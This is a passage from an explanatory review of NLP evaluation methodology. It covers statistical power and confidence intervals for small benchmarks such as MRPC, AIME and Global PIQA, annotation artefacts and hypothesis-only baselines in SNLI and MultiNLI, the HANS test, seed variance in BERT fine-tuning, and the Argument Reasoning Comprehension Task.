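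The average claimed gains overstate the gains to expect in future, because they leave out papers that claimed no gain and include comparisons with weak early models. Card and colleagues found that gains shrank by about a quarter of a point for every extra point of accuracy in the previous best model, and they used this trend to forecast the next gain on each task. The forecast exceeds the minimum detectable effect on only one of the eight test sets, QNLI. The forecasts are rough, as the negative one for WNLI shows, but they suggest that by 2020 even test sets of nearly 10,000 items were becoming too small to detect the next gain reliably.

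Solving the formula for *n* shows that MRPC would need about 12,000 items, nearly seven times as many as it has, to detect a gain of 0.63 points with 80% power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the ratio of a benchmark's actual size to the size needed to detect the reported gap. For MRPC, this ratio is about 0.15. A low ratio means that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably, not that the two models are equally good or that a significant result was wrong.

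### What the weak tests did to published claims

The 14 papers that Card and colleagues surveyed made 57 claims of a new best result, mostly without a significance test on the test set. For each claim, they used the other comparisons to predict the gain and the agreement between models, then calculated how much power a test would have had. They predicted adequate power for 26 of the 57 comparisons, or 46%. Average predicted power was 70%, but at least a quarter of the comparisons had power close to 100%, while another quarter had 41% or less.

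They also estimated that 29 of the 57 gains, or 51%, would have been significant. Eight of those came from comparisons without adequate power.

The remaining claims could still be true. The better system can still score higher on a test with low statistical power, and most of these papers reported results on several tasks. A slight lead on each of eight independent test sets is much stronger evidence for a new model than any one of those leads, because if the two models were equally good, the new one would lead on all eight only once in 256 tries. Card and colleagues left claims about multiple tasks for later work.

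Their approach to predicting power worked well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark for which they had agreement figures on both the development and test sets. Using only the development set, they identified 19 of 143 submissions as having at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best. Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set, close to what the theory predicts. Only 3 of the other 124 were. Researchers can therefore estimate in advance whether a test set is likely to detect an improvement, provided that the development set resembles the test set and they haven't tuned too heavily on the development set. With a development set as small as RTE's 277 items, the estimate would be much rougher.

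A significant result from a weak test also tends to overstate the gain. Suppose the true gain on MRPC is 11 items and the systems disagree on 104. The power is then about 19%, so roughly four studies in five would miss the gain. In the fifth, the measured lead must be at least 20 items to be significant. Every study that detects the gain therefore overstates it by a factor of at least 1.8, and by about 2.4 on average.

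Card and colleagues give a similar example with 500 items, where the true gain is 2 points and the two models agree on 90% of the items. The power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. The 500 items would be enough if the true gain were 4 points or the models agreed on 97.5% of the items.

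If researchers publish mainly their significant results, many published gains will be inflated by chance, as they are when researchers report only the best of many seeds. With a weak test, the worse model can also come out significantly ahead, but in the MRPC example this accounts for fewer than 1% of significant results, so the direction of a significant gain is much more trustworthy than its size.

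McNemar's test compares two trained models, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. On MRPC, this variation was larger than the average claimed gain, even after Mosbach and colleagues had made BERT's fine-tuning more stable.

Card and colleagues recommended either enlarging MRPC and SST or no longer using them to compare models. They also asked that researchers release their fine-tuned models, or that leaderboards publish development set predictions, so that others could count how often models disagreed. Studies that used human ratings of generated text also tended to have too little data to detect small differences. In the most common design at EMNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference, three people rated each of 100 items. Given the variation between raters and items that Card and colleagues found in most of their data, this design could reliably detect only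 differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

### Tests with 30 or 100 items

Many newer tests are even smaller than MRPC. An extreme case is AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, which is relevant here only for its size.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models on the 2024 questions with 20 random seeds each. The seeds affected how the models sampled the words of their answers, and the models themselves stayed the same. Scores swung by up to 15 points between runs of one model. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so that is a difference of four or five answers. On another competition with 40 questions, the swings reached 13 points. (The paper calls swings of 5 to 15 points a "standard deviation", but the largest standard deviation in its main results for AIME 2024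 is 8.9, so they are probably ranges.)

Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the evaluations under uniform conditions. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests after further training a small DeepSeek model. Averaged over ten seeds on AIME 2024, the original model scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the gains was significant. DeepScaleR, which started from the same DeepSeek model, still outperformed it, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 questions and leading clearly on the 2025 ones.

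Hochlehnert and colleagues advise using at least ten seeds on tests this small. Repeated runs average out luck in the sampled answers, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

Having so few questions also makes overfitting hard to diagnose. FastCuRL, another descendant of the DeepSeek model, gained 7.6 points on the 2024 questions and 4.7 on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such smaller gains on the newer questions as a sign of overfitting. But the 2.9-point difference is about one standard error, counting only the variation between seeds, so it could easily be noise.

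In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models up to 80 times on four small mathematics tests to study how many runs it takes for a ranking to settle. Many papers report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. On AIME 2024 and 2025, rankings by pass@*k* often hadn't settled after 80 runs, while rankings by average accuracy did settle.

They also propose declaring no winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule will miss some real differences, because when two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the gap between the models is already about 2.8 times its standard error, well beyond the usual 1.96. The intervals describe accuracy on a fixed set of questions, so their width shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, however few questions there are.

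In low-resource languages, a small test is often the only one available. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, tried to improve models for such languages by replacing some words in the English training text with translations. For Igbo, Yoruba and Amharic, one of the few available tests was Global PIQA, which has 100 questions per language about physical common sense. From one version of a model saved during training to the next, scores moved by up to 16 points in Igbo, 10 in Yoruba and 6 in Amharic, compared with 0.6 to 1.1 points on German benchmarks.

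The method's effect on Igbo is much smaller than those swings. When the word replacements covered the whole range of English text, the score went from 65 to 68 for a model with 345 million weights, and from 72 to 71 for one with 1.3 billion. As on WNLI, a net gain of three items can't be significant, no matter how many items the two models disagree on. Sedova and colleagues acknowledge the noise, and most of their evidence comes from languages such as German and French, where they cut down the training text to imitate scarcity.

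With so few disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer than using the formula for *z*. Five wins and no losses would happen by chance 6% of the time, counting both directions, and six wins and no losses 3% of the time. A system therefore needs a net lead of at least six items to reach the 5% level, no matter how large the test. Six items are 0.3 points on MRPC, 6 points on the Igbo test and 20 points on a single run of AIME.

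Some benchmark makers now state these limits. *PolyRoute* (2026) presents a benchmark of 322 items in 12 languages, or about 26 per language. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average. At the stricter 1% significance level, the smallest difference the benchmark can detect between them is 3.6 points, but the largest gap is 2.8. Within one language, two systems that disagreed on a quarter of the items would have to be 34 points apart for the benchmark to detect a difference. *PolyRoute* therefore doesn't rank systems by language.

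### Intervals for small tests

On a small test, the error bars on a single score can also include impossible values above 100%. For a system that gets 27 of 30 questions right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 79% to just above 100%. The same happens with scores of 28 and 29.

The method assumes that errors in the measured accuracy follow a symmetrical bell curve, and it calculates the curve's width, the standard error, as if the measured accuracy were the true one. With a few thousand items, neither assumption matters much. With 30 items and a score near 100%, the true accuracy can be much further below the score than above it, and a score that is high by chance also makes the standard error too small.

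The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true accuracy. Suppose a model gets 27 out of 30 examples right, a score of 90%. If its true accuracy were 75%, the standard error would be 7.9 points and the score would be 1.9 standard errors too high, so the interval includes 75%. The full interval runs from 74% to 97%. For 30 out of 30, where the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

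Bowyer and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed items with replacement and recalculates the score each time. Its intervals were too narrow on small tests too. The bootstrap can only reuse the items it has, so if a system got all 30 items right, every new sample also scores 100%. *PolyRoute* recommends a bootstrap for comparing systems. This is more defensible with its 322 items, since Bowyer and colleagues only simulated tests of up to 100 items.

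Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals worked best for comparing two systems on the same few items. The method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. It can also give the probability that one system is better than the other, which is usually what the reader wants to know. It also works for F1, where the standard formula doesn't apply because F1 isn't a simple average over items. But the Bayesian interval for 27 correct answers out of 30 is still 22 points wide, because a better interval doesn't make a small test more informative.

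### Small careful tests and large flawed ones

There is still a good argument for small tests. Items that every system gets right don't help compare systems, so a 1,000-item test with 900 trivial items separates two systems no better than its 100 hard items would alone. Adding items also doesn't correct wrong labels or annotation artefacts.

Bowman and Dahl therefore argue that a moderate number of items is enough if the labels are reliable and the items are hard for current systems. Many of the tests that Bowyer and colleagues discuss are small because good items need experts to write them. FrontierMath, for example, had around 300 problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians.

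Careful labelling makes a measured difference more meaningful, but it doesn't make a small difference easier to detect. If two systems disagree on 20% of the items in a carefully written 200-item test, the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points. Such a test can show that a new system is much better than an old one, as often happens soon after a hard benchmark appears, but it can't rank leading systems that are within two points of each other.

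The problem gets worse as accuracy approaches 100%. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 80% to 81% removes the same share of the remaining errors as going from 98% to 98.1%. They estimate that detecting the first gain takes a few thousand test items, and detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many.

The agreement formula from Card and colleagues gives somewhat different numbers. Two systems at 80% and 81% would disagree on about 13% of items, so detecting the difference would take about 10,000 items. "A few thousand" is enough only if they disagree on about 5% or less. At 98%, the gain is smaller, but this is partly offset because the systems make few errors to disagree about. Detecting it would take somewhat more than 100,000 items, which is over ten times as many as for the gain from 80% to 81%, but not a hundred times as many.

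Either figure is out of reach for most tasks. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, assuming 45 seconds per label and pay of $15 an hour. They expect few datasets ever to get that much funding, and they expect those that do to reinforce the field's focus on a few well-resourced languages and tasks.

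## Guessing the answer from half the input in SNLI and MultiNLI

SNLI has 10,000 test pairs, and MultiNLI, the dataset behind GLUE's MNLI task, has test sets nearly as large, so luck explains little of a high score on either. A system can still do surprisingly well on both without reading the premises, because annotators left clues to the labels in the hypotheses they wrote.

### The writers' habits

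Workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses in the same way as SNLI's, one for each label. Its premises come from more varied sources than SNLI's photo captions, including fiction, letters, telephone conversations and a report on the September 11 attacks.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* describes the shortcuts that workers seem to have taken. One SNLI caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis blurs a detail ("at least three people"), the neutral one adds a motive ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction adds "not". Over hundreds of thousands of sentences, these recipes tied particular words to particular labels:

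| Label | Telltale words | Likely recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, person | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a detail or reason that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably on the list because so many captions describe dogs. Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The sample hypotheses shown to SNLI workers, about two dogs in a field, include "animals", "outdoors" and the phrase "to catch a stick". Length is also a clue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

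### A classifier that never sees the premise

To measure how well these clues predict the label, the study trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses and their labels. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% right on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. No single word is frequent enough to explain these results, so the classifier must be combining many clues.

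A hypothesis-only baseline is a model that is given the hypothesis but not the premise. It is a type of partial-input baseline, which is any model given only part of each example, such as the options of a multiple-choice question without the question. A system that scores 85% on SNLI looks less impressive compared with the 67% that a hypothesis-only baseline scores than with the 34% from always guessing the most common label.

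The study then split each test set into "Easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "Hard" items, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, the best of the three retrained neural models, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

The study concludes that such models rely heavily on artefacts, but the split also supports a more favourable reading. A model that used only fastText's clues would get every Hard item wrong. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have used the premise. Some Hard items are probably also hard for ordinary reasons, such as a doubtful label.

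Removing the Easy examples wouldn't produce a clean dataset either. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then indicates that the label is entailment or neutral.

### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them:

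| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Labelled pairs | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | Written by workers | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | Automatic, labelled by workers | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
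| SciTail | Automatic, labelled by workers | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | Automatic, labelled by workers | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Automatic, labelled by workers | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Automatic, labelled by workers | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

(MultiNLI's scores are for the development set with familiar genres.)

The gains are largest where workers wrote the hypotheses, and Poliak and colleagues found no clear pattern beyond that. But the baseline fails on exactly the four smallest datasets, where it gave every item the same label. The network may simply have had too few examples to learn from. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* cites an earlier study that found negation, among other features, helps predict the labels in SICK, so SICK at least probably contains clues.

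*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tested new ways of collecting hypotheses. Hypothesis-only models did worse on the resulting data than on data collected in the usual way. But the paper warns that its training sets were too small for these scores to be informative, and that the new data may have been of lower quality. A low-resource dataset can therefore pass the hypothesis-only test just because it is small.

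The clues also differ between datasets. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge from the meaning of the words, without inferring anything from a premise. The baseline beat the best published system on SPR by 6 points. In FN+, a program replaced words in existing sentences, often breaking the grammar ("That is the way the system creations"). In a sample of sentences that the baseline labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

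### The HANS test

A hypothesis-only baseline can reveal clues in a dataset's hypotheses, but it can't detect shortcuts that depend on comparing the two sentences. In SNLI, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.2% of the other pairs, so a model could learn that shared words mean entailment. Translating the premise and hypothesis separately can remove some of this overlap.

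McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to catch three such shortcuts. In each example below, the shortcut gives "entailment" and the right answer is "not entailment":

| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
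| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. The shortcuts predict entailment, which is correct for only half of the templates, so a model that always gives that answer scores 50% overall and 0% on the other half.

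Few pairs in MultiNLI count against these shortcuts. The training set has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation. That leaves 128 pairs, out of 392,702 in the training set, that neither shortcut handles.

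McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including the smaller version of BERT. All four nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS, and they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where that answer was wrong. BERT did somewhat better than the others, but it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The test is harder for people than MultiNLI is. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they weren't making the same mistake as the models.

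Adding 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training set fixed most of the problem, and BERT's MultiNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of training. BERT did well on several of these. But when they left out the entailed passive sentences and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the entailed ones, apparently because it had learned that passives are never entailed.

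### One hundred BERTs

The HANS result for BERT came from a single model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same version of BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seeds.

Unlike the BERT runs on RTE, none of these failed. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MultiNLI development set, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. On the HANS items where the shortcuts fail, they were much further apart:

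| Test items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, overlap shortcut fails | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| — of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| HANS, subsequence shortcut fails | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HANS, constituent shortcut fails | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

Every run was tested on the same 1,000 swapped pairs, so differences between test items can't explain the 66-point range. Using the same code, one researcher who trained BERT once could have reported that it fails to distinguish subjects from objects, while another could have reported that it gets two thirds of such cases right.

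The MultiNLI score doesn't help much in choosing among these runs, because very few of its items distinguish a model that uses word order from one that doesn't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, much like the under-specification that later papers blamed for unstable fine-tuning. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that supports this. The runs that handled overlap relatively well and the runs that didn't were in separate "basins", which are regions of weights that fit the training data well. The weights between these basins fit the data worse.

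Researchers are still trying to stop models from learning these shortcuts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) pairs the main model with a hypothesis-only model during training, so that examples whose labels can be guessed from the hypothesis count for less. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions, where the clues were the familiar words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

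*UNMASK* (2026) combines this kind of training with an automatic search for shortcuts. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS items where the overlap shortcut fails. UNMASK raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MultiNLI score by about one point. But 54.3% is close to guessing, and the standard deviation over three seeds was 18.9 points. Simpler ways of finding shortcuts reached about 40% with one seed, so UNMASK's advantage over them could be luck.

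Researchers also use HANS to test newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI, and its method improved their HANS scores, mainly on non-entailed items. It used HANS only for the final evaluation, not to select models.

### Why a bigger dataset keeps the clues

MultiNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples as RTE, but its size didn't remove the shortcuts. Collecting more pairs from the same workers with the same instructions would leave the proportions of pairs that fit the overlap shortcut and pairs that contradict it about the same.

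In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) state this argument mathematically. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label, so the answer depends entirely on how the words combine. They argue that tests of language understanding should meet this condition, and that datasets written by people almost never will.

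Suppose "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative film reviews, but a writer who thinks of a negative review containing it discards the idea with probability *r*. All of the positive reviews with the word survive, and a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones. The proportion of reviews containing "amazing" that are positive is therefore

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

This is 50% when *r* = 0 and 67% when *r* = 0.5. The number of reviews doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them only brings the measured proportion closer to 67%.

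To test whether a word is an artefact, Gardner and colleagues compare the share of its occurrences that have a given label, *p̂*, with the share expected if the word were uninformative, *p*₀:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, and *p*₀ is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, published word counts for about a third of SNLI's training set. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in the hypotheses, and 84% of those are contradictions, so

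*z* = (0.84 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,747) = 0.507 / 0.0113 = 45

"Nobody" is a stronger sign of contradiction, at 93%, but it occurs only 592 times and its *z* is 31. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5, which both words far exceed.

With enough data, the test also detects weak clues. A word with 36% of its occurrences under one label, barely above a third, has a *z* of 2.8 after 2,400 occurrences and 5.7 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues accordingly found many fewer artefacts in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole. The same annotation habits produced both, so a small dataset that passes this test may still contain many clues.

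Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models had learned to associate such words with labels, by giving a model a single word as input. A model trained on SNLI gave a label a probability 8 to 15 points higher when the word had a high *z* for that label than when it had a low one. For a model trained on RTE the difference was 2 points, which they attributed to RTE's much smaller size. However, the two models had different designs, and both were trained on text very unlike a one-word input.

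The definition is stricter than many applications need. In real film reviews, "amazing" usually signals approval, and a program that sorts reviews ought to use it. Gardner and colleagues accept this, but they object to treating the program's score as a measure of how well it understands language.

### A few people write most of the examples

Hiring more writers dilutes habits that differ from person to person, such as favourite phrases, but not habits that all the writers picked up from the same instructions.

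Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied the personal habits. They compared MultiNLI with two multiple-choice datasets and found that a few people had written a large part of each. They then fine-tuned BERT with and without a code identifying each example's writer:

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the busiest writer | Accuracy without writer (%) | Accuracy with writer (%) |
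|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 52.2 | 56.4 |

Adding the writer's identity to the input raised accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA wasn't statistically significant. In the two smaller datasets, BERT could also often identify the writers who contributed the most examples from the text alone.

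This inflates scores when the same people write the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by five of the less busy writers, trained on the rest, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five groups of writers per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with the random split for every group, though the 23-point figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 44 questions. On MultiNLI, the change ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

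To test whether new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out one writer at a time who had contributed many examples, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on the two smaller datasets, but only marginally on MultiNLI. The questions in the smaller datasets therefore weren't inherently hard, and BERT had done worse on them because it hadn't been trained on that person's writing.

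Personal habits therefore caused the most trouble in the smaller datasets, while MultiNLI's problems come mainly from habits its writers shared. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. A dataset with 380 writers would lose little variety this way, but one in a language with only five available writers would lose much of it.

### Being able to ignore the premise

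The early papers found that the hypothesis gives the answer away and quickly concluded that models aren't doing inference. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) object to that step in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A person who studied from examples full of giveaways might still learn the task properly if the premises were available.

They took 300 SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it crosses the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis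 would give the same label as before and nearly always be wrong.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI, labelled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 91% on the original test set. The edits covered six kinds of label change, with 50 pairs each. The model scored between 76% and 90% on five of them but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, which contradicts the paper's description of accuracy as consistently above 70%. These results show that the model uses the premise but does worse when clues in the hypothesis point to the wrong label.

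Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They take a pair that a model has called entailment or contradiction, replace the premise with a random one from the same dataset, and see whether the answer changes. The right answer is now almost always "neutral", as a check of 50 MultiNLI pairs confirmed. (They had to leave out SNLI. Its captions are so alike that a random one often contradicts the hypothesis.)

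Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47 to 82% of the time when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. In the remaining cases, they kept their original label of entailment or contradiction. In five of the six model families, the larger version changed its answer less often than the smaller one.

Models fine-tuned on RTE changed their answers 97 to 100% of the time when given a random premise. This is limited evidence that models learn well from small datasets, because a model that relied on word overlap would also get a perfect score. RTE has only two labels, so the test covers only pairs that the model had called entailment. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a word-overlap model would switch to "not entailment". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could pass their test and still fail HANS.

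Solved examples in a prompt can have a similar effect to training. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the MultiNLI pairs when its prompt had no examples and on 62% when it had nine, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised parts of the benchmark, but they couldn't check its training data.

The problem was easy to fix in fine-tuned models. Adding randomly paired sentences labelled "neutral" to the training set raised the share of changed answers from 71.5% to 99.7% for T5-large, another language model, and left its accuracy at 89.3%. As with the extra HANS pairs, the added training examples were of the same kind as the test items, so the improvement doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

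### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can write examples as well as label them, and they might be expected to have fewer lazy habits than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source by hand, then trained hypothesis-only versions of BERT:

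| Writer | Labels judged correct (%) | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7 | 72 |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 96 |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the workers', but its hypotheses alone were enough to predict almost every label. Checking labels, the usual quality control, would not have revealed this. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Like the workers, the models also reused words from the instructions. "Couch", from the example about the dogs, became a sign of contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses.

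Hypotheses written by GPT-4 contain many of the same clues as those written by people. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Testing an SNLI-trained model on GPT-4 data would therefore reward these shortcuts even more than testing it on SNLI does.

The follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), found that a simple classifier using only the ten most informative words passed 60% accuracy on each model's data, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The model-written sentences also contained gender stereotypes similar to those in SNLI. All three models date from 2023, and nobody filtered their output, so newer models or a filtering step may give better results.

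Papers that introduce datasets now often report a hypothesis-only check, but the result depends on how the check is run. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, gave two Gemma models only the hypotheses. Their F1 scores fell from 77–88 to 21–29, below the 33.3 that guessing would give, and the paper takes this as evidence that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts.

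A score below chance doesn't do much to rule out clues in the hypotheses, though. A model that answers "neutral" whenever it sees no premise gets a macro-averaged F1 of about 17 on three equally common labels, whether or not the hypotheses contain clues. The earlier studies trained their classifiers on hypotheses from the dataset they were testing. Both Gemma models are general-purpose assistants, and unless someone trained them on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, they had no opportunity to learn its writers' habits.

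## An argument test of 444 items that BERT seemed to pass

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has 1,970 items in all, fewer than RTE's training set. In 2019, a fine-tuned BERT model came within three points of ordinary people's score on the task, but the researchers who trained it argued that its score was meaningless.

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the test around warrants. A warrant is the assumption, usually unstated, that connects a reason to a claim. Each item gives a reason, a claim and two possible warrants, along with the topic of the debate, and the system has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim:

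- **Reason:** People can choose not to use Google.
- **Claim:** Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Right warrant:** Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- **Wrong warrant:** All other search engines redirect to Google.

### How workers wrote the warrants

The arguments came from readers' comments on 188 New York Times debates. Workers on Mechanical Turk marked which side each of 5,000 comments took and summarized its reasons. Other workers then took a reason and wrote a wrong warrant, an assumption under which the reason would support the opposite of the commenter's claim. After a check removed the least logical 30% of these warrants, workers created the right warrants by changing the remaining ones as little as possible so that they supported the original claim. The process cost about $6,000, or $3 per finished item.

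The right warrant is therefore an edited version of the wrong one, and often the easiest edit is to add "not".

Habernal and colleagues split the items by the year of the debate, with 1,210 for training (2011 to 2015), 316 for development (2016) and 444 for testing (2017). They gave 173 people ten questions each, drawn from 100 of the test items. Participants averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference.

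*SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) describes a public competition on the task. The best of the 21 systems scored 71.2%, and no other passed 61%. Only three systems beat the random baseline significantly, but that baseline was a single set of random guesses that happened to score 52.7%. Compared with the true chance level of 50%, a score of 55% on 444 items is significant, and 15 systems reached it.

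### The best of 20 runs

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on the task with 20 random seeds:

| Who took the test | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version, all 20 runs | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| BERT, larger version, 15 runs that trained properly | 71.6 | — | 77.0 |
| BERT, smaller version | 62.3 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
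| People without special training | 79.8 | — | — |

(The human average actually covers all 173 participants, including those with training.)

Five of the larger model's 20 runs failed to train, as many did on RTE, and scored near chance. The best run was 2.8 points below the human average, but a typical successful run was 8 points below it, and the mean of all 20 was nearly 13 below.

The 77.0% is also the highest of 20 *test* scores, so the run was chosen and scored on the same data. The 15 working runs had a standard deviation of 4 points. If their scores followed a bell curve, the best would be about 78.5%, so luck is enough to explain the best run's lead over the others. Even for that one model, a test of 444 items has a margin of error of 3.9 points either way, which is more than the gap between its score and the human average.

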